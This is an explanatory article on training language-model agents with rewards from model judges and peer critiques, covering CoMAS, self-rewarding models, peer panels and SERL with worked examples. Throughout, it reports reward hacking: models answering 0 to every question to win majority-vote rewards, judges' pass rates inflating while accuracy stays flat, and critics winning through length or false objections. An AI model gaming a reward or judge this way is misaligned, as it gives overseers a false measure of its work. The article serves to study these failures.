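# Training AI agents on a language model's scores of their peers' solutions: how such rewards work and how they fail

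## What is a reward made from a judge's scores of other agents' answers?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probability of each possible next token. Developers first train a model to continue existing text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the weights to make answers like the high-reward ones more likely.

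In mathematics and programming, developers can often base the reward on ground truth, meaning a known correct answer or a mechanical check, such as a set of unit tests, that settles whether a solution is right. An essay or a piece of career advice has no such check, so some developers use a language model's grade of the answer as the reward. A model used this way is called a judge. In the most self-contained version of the idea, a group of models grade one another while all of them are in training. Each is an agent, meaning a language model acting in a role. A solver proposes a solution, a critic lists its faults, and a scorer reads both and gives a number.

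### One step of training

An agent's policy is the rule, set by its weights, by which it produces text. Reinforcement learning samples an answer from the policy, scores it and nudges the weights. In simplified notation, the update at the centre of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

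where $x$ is the question, $y$ the sampled answer, $\theta$ the weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability of that answer under the current policy. The gradient on the right is the direction of change in the weights that makes $y$ more probable. The factor in front compares the reward $r$ with a baseline $b$, roughly the score one would expect for that question. An answer above the baseline becomes more likely and an answer below it less likely. Nothing in the update records why the answer scored well, and many implementations give every token in it the same credit, so a slip in the middle of a well-rewarded answer gets reinforced along with the rest.

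A widely used baseline comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The trainer samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question, scores them all, and gives answer $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

so that each answer competes only with its siblings. Trainers usually also cap how far one update can move the policy, and many add a penalty, with a strength written $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

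The main alternative does without a reward number during training. It starts from preference pairs: two answers to one question, one of them marked better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a model can learn from such pairs directly. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference copy. Training then minimises

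$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. This method, DPO for short, is simpler and cheaper than reinforcement learning. Its weakness is that a fixed set of pairs goes stale. As Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out, the pairs may cover the policy's answers poorly once the policy has changed. And DPO leaves the original question standing, because somebody or something still has to say which answer is better.

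### Where the number comes from

An answer key or a test suite gives the most objective reward, because a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the submitted code. However, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward for the final answer ignores the steps that led there, so a lucky guess with invented working earns as much as a careful derivation.

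When people can compare answers but cannot write an answer key, developers train a reward model. Human raters pick between two answers, and the model learns to score answers so that the difference between the two scores predicts the raters' choice. It can then score new answers without human raters. It also learns to reward other traits that tended to sway the raters, such as the authoritative tone and tidy formatting that Wang and colleagues mention.

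A third family uses no outside information at all. Confidence rewards pay the model for giving its own words high probability. Majority-vote rewards sample many answers to a question, find the most common final answer, and pay 1 to every sample that matches it and 0 to the others. Both rest on the hope that confidence or agreement goes along with being right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what such rewards do when they are optimised. If the majority answer starts with probability $p$, one round of majority-vote training moves it towards

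$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts with a probability of 40% moves toward about 64%, and the formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Their experiments fit this. When they trained a small model with a confidence reward on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, the correctness of its top answer changed on only 3. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave. Voting also requires final answers that a program can match against each other, which rules out most prose.

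A judge can be used on the widest range of tasks, since it can grade anything it can read. It may return a single score or work through a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the question. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request a museum might make for five obscure ancient artifacts. Its criteria include listing exactly five items, choosing each from a different culture and period, and giving each one's historical significance. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the usual calculation. The judge answers true or false for each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. Some judges also see a correct answer for comparison. A reference-free judge sees only the question and the answer being graded, so its verdict is one model's opinion and is subject to that model's blind spots.

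Confidence, votes and the verdicts of the models in training are all intrinsic rewards, which means they come from the models' own outputs, with no outside label, verifier or human rating. An interaction reward is an intrinsic reward computed from what several agents write about each other's work.

### Why developers want to do without answer keys

One reason to use a judge is that some tasks, such as creative writing and open-ended questions, can have several good answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that training on checkable answers does not carry over easily to work whose quality nobody can check directly. Another reason is cost, because every new problem needs its own answer key or tests, and experts are expensive. Yang and colleagues add that human grading costs more as models' reasoning grows longer.

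The most ambitious reason for using judges is to train on problems at or beyond the edge of human ability, where He and colleagues say reliable labels become increasingly infeasible to get. The case for judges is also weakest here, because if no expert can grade the answer, a model about as able as the solver can do so only if checking is easier than solving. Checking is often easier, but in the clearest cases, such as compiling a program or checking a formal proof, a machine can do it without any judgment. Judges matter most where no such automatic checker exists. He and colleagues favour automatic checkers for long training runs, because a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the solver improves.

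### An invented example

Suppose a trainer asks a model for the average speed, over the whole trip, of a car that drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. The trip covers 120 km in three hours, so the answer is 40 km/h. The question, the four sampled answers and the verdicts below are invented. The "push" is an answer's reward minus the average reward of the four answers. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation to keep the numbers simple.

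| Answer | Reward from key | Push from key | Reward from judge | Push from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 km/h, since 120 km took 3 hours | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.50 |
| B: 45 km/h, halfway between 30 and 60 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.50 |
| C: 90 km/h, the sum of the two speeds | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| D: 30 km/h, the speed of the slower leg | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |

Rewards from the key train the model to write answers like A and to stop writing the others. The judge's rewards are partly useful because they make C and D less likely, but they reinforce B as strongly as A. If the model already writes B more often than A, B gets most of the reinforcement. After some rounds, C and D disappear. Every remaining answer then earns the average reward of 1, so the rewards no longer change the model, and learning stops while it still writes the wrong answer, B. The key would still have rewarded A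 more than B.

Preference pairs do not correct the mistake. The judge's verdicts yield A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D, but not A over B, the pair that would correct it.

Two measures describe how inaccurate this judge is. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, is one in three. Its judge–truth gap, the share of answers it accepts minus the share that are correct, is 50% minus 25%, or 25 percentage points. Neither figure shows whether the errors follow a pattern, which matters for training. If the judge accepted one wrong answer in three at random, correct answers would still earn more reward on average, and training could probably work despite the noise. But if it reliably accepts the halfway-speed argument, the policy can learn to use that argument.

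### Self-judging and peer judging

In self-judging, one model writes the answers and also grades them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs this way in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. In peer judging, other agents do the grading, as in the system that Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe in *CoMAS*. Peer judging is attractive because one agent may catch what another has missed.

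How often that happens depends on how different the peers are, and "peer" covers several arrangements. Two agents can share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts. In Yang and colleagues' translation system, SSR-Zero, a single model alternates between translating and judging. Agents can also be separate copies of one model that start out identical and can diverge during training. In Xue and colleagues' main experiments, all four agents start from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Only a further test pairs that model with one from another family, Meta's Llama.

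A copy of the solver that would itself have answered 45 km/h is unlikely to reject that answer. Lambert also cites evidence that language models favour their own answers over those of other models. Another problem is that when the solver and judge share weights, an update meant to change the solver also changes the judge. Four agents may therefore provide much less than four independent opinions, so it seems safer to treat peer judging among copies as a form of self-judging until experiments show otherwise.

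### Reward hacking and training collapse

Reward hacking, also called gaming, means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues cite a stricter, formal definition in which pursuing the measured reward must lower the true reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that was trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward and learned to give 0 as its final answer to every question. It calculated the right mass, 68.4 grams, for a problem about dissolving sucrose and found the right formula for one about a spinning wheel, but then answered 0 to both. All the samples agreed, so they all earned full reward.

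Training collapse is a lasting fall in real performance, or a loss of useful signal in the reward, during training. He and colleagues found that rewarding a model for the total probability of its text made its answers ever shorter, because each extra token lowers that probability, while rewarding low average uncertainty filled its answers with repetition. Collapse can also be limited to some tasks. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that had collapsed under a majority-vote reward in mathematics performed about as well as before on other kinds of task, perhaps because only their final answers had gone wrong and the reasoning before them remained mostly sound.

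Hacking is thus a gap between score and quality, while collapse is a decline in quality or in the signal itself. Either can occur alone. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge's pass rate on school mathematics problems rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%, which is hacking with hardly any fall in performance. Xue and colleagues saw collapse without hacking in one cut-down version of their system, where the reward drifted downwards as the agents became stricter judges and the trained agents ended up worse than untrained ones. The two often occur together. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the reward a model assigned to itself jumped suddenly at about the time its accuracy on held-out questions collapsed.

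Reward can rise during training because the agents are giving better answers or because they are gaming the judge. To tell which, researchers need a hidden check, a comparison with ground truth that they use only to audit the training and never show to the judge or turn into reward. Hidden checks require questions with known answers, so most experiments on judge-made rewards use mathematics, code and science problems, which could be scored without a judge. It is much harder to establish whether the results hold for essays and advice.

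## How does a discussion between agents become a reward?

CoMAS (Co-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems) turns a discussion between solvers, critics and scorers into a reward using only the scorer's grade, from 1 to 3. Xue and colleagues modelled the discussion on technical forums such as Stack Overflow, where people post answers and others criticize them. All the training questions have checkable answers, but the reward doesn't use those answers.

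### The discussion

The trainer starts with a pool of $l$ agents, each with its own weights, and gives them a question to discuss for $m$ rounds. Each round has three steps.

1. One agent reads the question and the recent discussion and writes a solution.
2. $n$ agents each write a critique of that solution. They can also read the recent discussion.
3. For every critique, an agent reads the question, the solution and that critique, and writes a score.

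The agent that acts at each step is chosen at random, with equal chances for all, so every agent practises all three roles and does about the same amount of work. When a round has several critiques, a different agent writes each one, as Xue and colleagues explain in their conference slides.

The solution and its critiques then join the discussion history, which keeps only the last $\kappa$ rounds so that it fits into a model's input. The history excludes the scores, so a later solver can see others' solutions and the critics' objections, but not whether the scores favored the solution or its critics.

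The main experiments use four agents, eight rounds, one critique per solution and a history of two rounds. One discussion therefore produces eight solutions, eight critiques and eight scores. One agent can hold several roles in the same round. If the agent for each role is drawn independently, the scorer wrote the solution, the critique or both in 7 of every 16 rounds on average. But the scoring prompt doesn't include authors' names, and all four agents start as copies of one model, so early in training it probably makes little difference whose text the scorer reads.

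The prompts vary slightly by subject. In the science version, the solver must work step by step and put its answer, a decimal number without a unit, in a marked box. The critic must point out every possible error and defect and explain what is wrong and why, without retelling the solution at length. The critic's prompt doesn't allow for a solution with no faults. Xue and colleagues chose this wording to counter language models' tendency to agree with what they read.

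The scorer must consider whether the critique is reasonable, briefly give its reasons, and write a whole number between two tags so that a program can extract it. The prompt contains one sample verdict, in which a calculation error makes the answer wrong and the score is 1.

### From one score to three rewards

The score settles the rewards of both the solver and the critic.

| Score | Meaning | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
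|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The solution is completely correct and none of the objections holds | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Some objections hold, but they are minor and leave the solution correct overall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | At least one objection is fatal and explains a wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

If $\tau$ is the score, the formulas are

$$r_{\text{solver}} = \frac{\tau - 1}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{critic}} = \frac{3 - \tau}{2} = 1 - r_{\text{solver}}$$

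The scorer's own reward depends only on format:

$$r_{\text{scorer}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the program can read a score of 1, 2 or 3} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a solution has more than one critique, it has more than one score, and the formula for the solver does not specify how to combine them.

Xue and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, though it is strictly constant-sum because the two rewards add up to 1. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of split in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and note that the distinction does not affect the game's equilibria, the points at which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on a language model's verdicts.) Their judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic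 gets 0.25. CoMAS uses one verdict per critique, with only three possible levels, so one odd verdict can move the entire reward from one side to the other.

The CoMAS scale also misses some cases because it uses one score for two judgments, whether the solution is right and whether the critique is. For example, the solution may be wrong while the critic objects to a correct line and misses the real mistake. A 3 does not fit because the solution is incorrect, and a 1 does not fit because the objection is not fatal. Ideally both agents would earn little, but no score can do that when their rewards must add up to 1. For the same reason, a critic that honestly reports finding no fault in a correct solution earns 0, even though both agents have done good work.

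### How the rewards change the weights

Each agent collects everything it wrote, in any role, along with the reward for each text. GRPO would be awkward here because it compares several answers to the same prompt, and in CoMAS the prompt changes as the discussion moves from round to round. Xue and colleagues instead use the algorithm from Hu, Liu and colleagues' *REINFORCE++* (2025), which compares each text with the whole batch.

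The calculation begins with an advantage for each token, a number that determines how strongly the update makes that token more or less likely. For token $t$ of a text $o$, written in response to a prompt $p$, it is

$$A_t = r(o) - \beta \sum_{\lambda=t}^{|o|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_\lambda \mid p, o_{<\lambda})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_\lambda \mid p, o_{<\lambda})}$$

Here $r(o)$ is the reward for the whole text, and the sum runs from token $t$ to the end of the text. The sum is large when the rest of the text is much more probable under the current policy than under the reference copy. Subtracting it penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference copy. This is the usual KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

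In Xue and colleagues' table of settings, however, the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.0. The second term is therefore zero, so each token gets the reward of the text it belongs to, and the agents aren't penalized for drifting from the original model.

The algorithm then normalises the advantages as GRPO does, except that it takes the mean and standard deviation over the agent's whole batch. Writing $\hat{A}_t$ for the normalised advantage, it finally adjusts the weights to raise the sum, over all tokens, of

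$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. A token with a positive advantage stops gaining once it is 20% more probable than before, and one with a negative advantage stops losing once it is 20% less probable. This clipping restrains a single update. Many updates in the same direction can still carry an agent a long way.

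Hu and colleagues prefer whole-batch comparison partly because the small groups in GRPO give unreliable averages and encourage overfitting, where a model learns its training questions without getting better at new ones. In one test, they trained on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on the 2025 competition, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. However, the batch average doesn't account for difficulty, so a mediocre solution to an easy question may be reinforced more than a good attempt at a hard one. Hu and colleagues offer a second version that first subtracts the average reward for the same prompt, but CoMAS uses the version without this step.

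The four Qwen agents in the main experiments train on 2,000 questions: 600 of the harder problems from a mathematics collection, 600 programming tasks, and 800 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The trainer goes through them once, in about 31 batches of 64. A run this short might not reveal a slow change in the agents' standards.

Xue and colleagues report that the number of texts the agents write grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, from 48,000 for one agent to 768,000 for four. The time increases only from 11.7 to 12.5 hours because the agents write in parallel. The reported total of 25.2 billion generated tokens for four agents appears to be an upper limit, since it equals 768,000 times 32,768, the combined length limit for a prompt and a response. The real count was probably much lower.

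### A worked example: the copper wire

Xue and colleagues print a discussion of a problem in which the task is to find the length, in centimetres, of a copper wire with a diameter of 0.25 mm and a mass of 22 g, given that copper has a density of 8.96 g/cm³. The volume is 22/8.96, or about 2.455 cm³. The radius is 0.0125 cm, so the cross-section is about 0.000491 cm². Dividing the volume by the cross-section gives a length of about 5,000 cm.

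The first solver writes the radius as 0.125 cm, ten times too large, and gets 49.14 cm. The critic catches this error but also makes two baseless objections, and it still gets 49.14 with the corrected radius. The scorer correctly gives a 1 but attributes the error to the value of π, which was right.

The second solver answers 5000, which is correct apart from rounding. Its critic ends by accepting 5000 as reasonable and accurate. The scorer still mentions minor mistakes and gives a 2.

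The third solver uses the right method but miscalculates the cross-section and gets 4840, about 3% too short. With a two-round history, it should have been able to see the correct answer, 5000. The critic supplies the correct cross-section but then wrongly multiplies it by the volume and concludes that the wire is 2.38 cm long. The scorer dismisses the whole critique, including the correct cross-section, and gives a 3.

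To see how these verdicts would affect training, suppose one agent wrote all three solutions and all three critiques, and its batch contained nothing else. The solutions earn rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the critiques earn 1, 0.5 and 0. The six rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/6}$, or about 0.41, so the normalised advantages are as follows.

| Solution | Correct? | Score | Solver's reward | Critic's reward | Solver's advantage | Critic's advantage |
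|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.14 | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.22 | +1.22 |
| 5000 | Yes | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4840 | No | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1.22 | −1.22 |

The update makes the wrong answer, 4840, more likely and does not reinforce the correct answer, 5000. It also makes the third critique less likely, even though it contained the one correction the solution needed.

CoMAS puts an agent's scoring texts into the same batch, which changes these figures. If the same agent also wrote the three scores, each with a reward of 0, the mean of the nine rewards falls to 0.33 while the standard deviation stays at about 0.41. A reward of 1 then becomes an advantage of +1.63, a reward of 0.5 becomes +0.41, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.82. The correct solution is now reinforced, though much less than the wrong 4840. The three scoring texts each get −0.82, whether or not the score was sensible. The figures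 would differ again in a real batch, because each agent has texts from many questions and the average is taken over tokens, which gives long texts more weight.

Other systems avoid this mixing. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the same small Qwen model to write questions, solve them and judge the results. Its judge is also rewarded only for a readable format, but rewards are normalised separately for each role. Once all the judge's scores are readable, all its outputs receive the average reward for that role and so have no effect on the weights. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains one model to play both sides of zero-sum language games, also keeps a separate baseline for each side.

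Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, worked out why a shared average can destabilise training. They studied cooperating agents that share one final reward, where the agents' averages differ because some act more often than others. The expected squared size of agent $k$'s update is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that agent's rewards, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are those of the whole group. The further an agent's usual reward lies from the group's average, the larger its updates become. Separate averages raised their agents' average mathematics score by 5.6 points and largely removed the sudden spikes in update size.

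The same formula can be applied to roles within one CoMAS agent. In the copper-wire batch, the scoring rewards never vary and so contain no information, yet the factor for the scorer role is $(1/9)/(1/6)$, or two thirds. Averaging each role's rewards separately would bring this factor to zero. The shared average adds noise to the scorer role, on which all the other rewards depend, but it is unclear how much this hurts CoMAS in practice.

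### What the rewards encourage

The main strength of the split is that the agents can't raise their rewards as a group through lenient scoring. If all the scorers start giving 3s, solvers gain exactly what critics lose, so an agent that spends equal time in both roles still averages 0.5. When Xue and colleagues dropped the scorer and rewarded critics for agreeing with one another, the agents ended up approving everything.

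The same arithmetic means that the average reward can't measure progress. The rewards of a solver and its critic average 0.5 whatever the quality of their work, even if critics win every exchange. Xue and colleagues present reward curves that stay near 0.5 as a sign that training is stable and balanced, but an average of 0.5 is not evidence of either. The curves for individual agents can show whether one agent is getting ahead of the others, but not whether any of them is improving.

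Such one-sided play occurred in Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, where the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every question because the judge was biased towards lengthy text. They restored the balance by capping critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the experiment, and deducting reward for any excess, though they acknowledge that such limits can keep a critic from explaining a point properly. CoMAS instructs its critics to be concise but does not penalise length, apart from limiting every response to 4,096 tokens. Its agents' responses grew steadily longer during training, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign of growing ability. They may be right, but a scorer that favours long texts could produce the same growth.

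The deeper difficulty is that solvers and critics both earn their rewards by convincing the scorer. Let $P(k)$ be the probability that the scorer gives the score $k$ after reading the question, the solution and the critique. The expected rewards are then

$$E[r_{\text{solver}}] = P(3) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(2), \qquad E[r_{\text{critic}}] = P(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(2)$$

Ground truth appears in neither expression. Being right helps a solver only to the extent that it makes a high score more likely.

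The design therefore depends on true points being easier to argue than false ones, which is plausible for many mistakes. If a critic shows exactly where a radius is ten times too large, the scorer can check the claim, but a critic that invents a mistake has no real error to show. If the scorer can follow such arguments, critics will learn to look for real faults and solvers will learn to avoid them. In the copper-wire discussion, though, the scorer could not reliably tell a good objection from a bad one.

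The incentive is worst when the solution is correct, because the critic can then earn reward only if the scorer accepts a false or trivial objection. Better instructions do not remove the problem. Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, and another that told it to present the strongest evidence against the solver. The reward was the same under both, so a critic that followed the first prompt and confirmed a correct solution gave up reward.

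The scorer has the opposite problem, because its reward does not depend on its verdict at all. Xue and colleagues intend this to keep scorers neutral, and it does mean that no scorer earns more by being generous or harsh. But it also provides no training in accuracy. If every readable score has the same advantage $c$, the average update for a given prompt, before clipping, is

$$c\sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid p) = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid p) = 0$$

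because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1. Individual updates push the scorer in various directions, but on average they cancel out. The penalty for unreadable scores teaches it to use the tags correctly, and nothing more.

A scorer's standards can still change, because the same weights also produce the agent's solutions and critiques. Practice at finding faults may make an agent a better scorer, or it may make the agent too likely to conclude that a fault exists. No reward favors either outcome, and because the KL weight is zero, no penalty keeps the scorer close to its original standards. Kenton and colleagues avoid this drift by freezing their judge, but a frozen judge cannot improve as the solver does.

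Xue and colleagues compared the rewards with ground truth at intervals during training. They turned each reward into a right-or-wrong verdict and measured its precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, and its recall, the share of correct answers that were accepted. At the start, precision was 39.5% and recall 20.3%, while 38.4% of all answers were correct. If the three figures describe the same set of answers, the scorers accepted about 20% of correct answers and 19% of wrong ones, which is hardly better than chance.

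By step 30, the last one reported, precision had risen to 50.1%, and Xue and colleagues conclude that the agents improved because the rewards became more accurate. However, precision tends to rise whenever more of the answers are correct, even if the scorer gets no better at telling right from wrong, and recall had fallen from 38.1% at step 10 to 29.0%. The same calculation gives acceptance rates at step 30 of about 29% for correct answers and 24% for wrong ones. Most of the improvement in this gap came within the first five steps, and the gap then stayed between 4 and 7 percentage points. The trained agents still gained a point or two on most benchmarks when working alone, so even a weak signal may have helped.

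## What other ways are there to turn model verdicts into rewards?

CoMAS requires a written critique before every score. Other designs leave out the critique and have a model grade answers directly or compare them two at a time. They also differ in whether and how they train the judge to judge well.

### One model that grades its own answers

The self-judging system that Yuan and colleagues described in January 2024 is the usual reference point. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey, describes it as the first widely noted training loop in which the answers and the reward signal improve together, and as the origin of the failure typical of such loops.

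Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B in three rounds, and only the last two used the model's own verdicts. In round 1, the model learned to imitate 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. To make the grading examples, the researchers had a version of the model grade answers that people had already ranked, and kept the gradings that matched the human ranking.

Rounds 2 and 3 then work as follows.

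1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model grades every answer from 0 to 5. It does this three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The trainer pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drops the pair if the scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, 3,964 of them in round 2 and 6,942 in round 3.

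An answer is graded by adding up to five points, which it earns for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, being useful, replying clearly and comprehensively in the style of an AI assistant, and showing expert knowledge. None of the points explicitly depends on whether the answer is true.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
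| Average answer length (round 1 = 100) | 100 | 142 | 234 |
| Judge's agreement with people on pairs of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The wins come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the gain may be due to length, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They also judged answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and found the same trend. The model probably got better at presenting its existing knowledge, but it did not improve at school mathematics.

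Most of the judge's improvement came from human data. Before it saw any grading examples, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. The examples, which came from human rankings, raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-judging added another 3. Yuan and colleagues also used an outside model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training.

In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) later ran the method without the human examples on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 52.4% before training and 51.3%, 50.0% and 51.2% after the three rounds. This suggests that the original success depended considerably on the human data, although Qwen3-8B had already been trained far more than Llama 2 and may have had less to gain.

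*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves a lower bound on how often a single self-rewarding update fails. Whatever the details of the algorithm, the bound stays high if the starting model spreads its probability thinly over many answers, unless the trainer draws a very large number of samples. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) warn in *J-Zero* that training on pairs a judge has ranked can reinforce that judge's biases. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their system could produce reward hacking.

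### Several models that grade each other

*Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single judge with a "Panel of Peers", three vision-language models that answer questions about images. The models use the same kind of image encoder but different language models (Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B). Each writes 15 answers to a question, then grades all 45, including its own, without being given the correct answer.

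A grade has five parts, each from 1 to 5: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If $s_{ij}(y)$ is the grade that model $i$ gives answer $y$ on part $j$, the reward is

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{5} s_{ij}(y)$$

The division by 25 is meant to put the reward between 0 and 1, although the minimum is 0.2 because the lowest score for each part is 1. The trainer pairs the best answer with the worst and keeps the pair only if the best one scores at least 0.85. All three models then train on the pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that corrects for answer length and needs no reference copy of the model. The models get no specific training as judges, so their grading changes only because they use the same weights to grade and to answer.

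The weak point is the rubric in the prompt, which scores verbosity from 1 (very concise) to 5 (highly detailed) and complexity from 1 (language a child could understand) to 5 (specialist vocabulary). The invented grades below show the consequence.

| Answer | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short and plain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
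| Right, long and technical | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, long and technical | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.76 |

A short, plain, correct answer can never reach the 0.85 needed to become the preferred answer. It also scores below a wrong answer that sounds expert, even when the graders notice the mistake.

The models' average score on 15 benchmarks, most of which have answer keys, still rose from about 48% to about 57%. Roughly six of the nine points came in the first round, and progress levelled off after the third. Some of the gain may reflect familiarity, since the training data included four of the benchmarks' training sets. On one of these four, ScienceQA, the Vicuna-based model went from 66.8% to 86.4%. On RealWorldQA, a test of everyday scenes that was not among the four, it fell from 54.8% to 53.0%.

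Hernandez and colleagues also trained the Vicuna-based model on the dataset's own answers to the same 900,000 questions. It reached 54%, compared with 57% when trained on the panel's preferences. They attribute the lower score to the dataset's short and noisy answers, so the comparison doesn't show that peer grades work better than a good answer key.

The clearest advantage of using several models is that they can learn skills from each other. When Hernandez and colleagues added a fourth model with almost no training in reading text within images, it picked up the skill from the others' answers. A model judging only its own answers would have had no such source. Independent grading seems to have mattered less. In a test that used the panel to pick the best answers, without any training, letting the models grade their own work made little difference, but having one model write all the answers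 made the results worse.

### Counting wins between pairs of answers

Numerical grades depend heavily on how the prompt describes the scale. Yuan and colleagues chose a five-point prompt that adds up points, and with it their starting model's agreement with people was 65.1%. With another five-point prompt, which described levels of quality instead, agreement was only 26.6%.

Ou and colleagues avoid scales altogether. In SERL, short for Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning, a model writes $N = 4$ answers to a prompt and compares every pair of them. It judges each pair $K = 4$ times, twice in each order, because judges often favour an answer for its position. The count follows the Copeland method, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win, except that SERL counts each judgment as a separate contest. With $M = N(N-1)/2$ pairs, the reward for answer $y$ is

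$$R(y) = \frac{\text{number of judgments that } y \text{ wins}}{M K}$$

The judge gets a reward too. If a judgment $J$ prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, then

$$R_{\text{judge}}(J) = \text{sign}\left(R(y_w) - R(y_l)\right)$$

which is 1 if the judgment agrees with the overall ranking, −1 if it disagrees and 0 if the two answers are level. GRPO then updates the same weights for both roles, normalising answers and judgments separately.

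Three of the invented answers to the earlier question about a car's average speed show how the count works, assuming they are equally long. The model easily rejects 90 km/h but usually accepts 45 km/h, so the correct answer wins only one of its four judgments against 45 km/h.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 km/h (correct) | – | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5/12 | +0.34 |
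| B: 45 km/h | 3 | – | 4 | 7 | 7/12 | +1.02 |
| C: 90 km/h | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | −1.36 |

The update reinforces the wrong answer B three times as strongly as the correct answer A. The judge's reward also favours the wrong answer. Eleven of the twelve judgments agree with the ranking B, A, C and earn 1, while the twelfth, which correctly preferred A to B, earns −1. After normalisation, each of the eleven has an advantage of +0.30 and the twelfth has −3.32. So the consistency reward trains the judge to agree with its own usual opinion, much as a majority-vote reward trains a solver to repeat its most common answer. The consistency reward helps when the judge's usual opinion is right and its errors are scattered.

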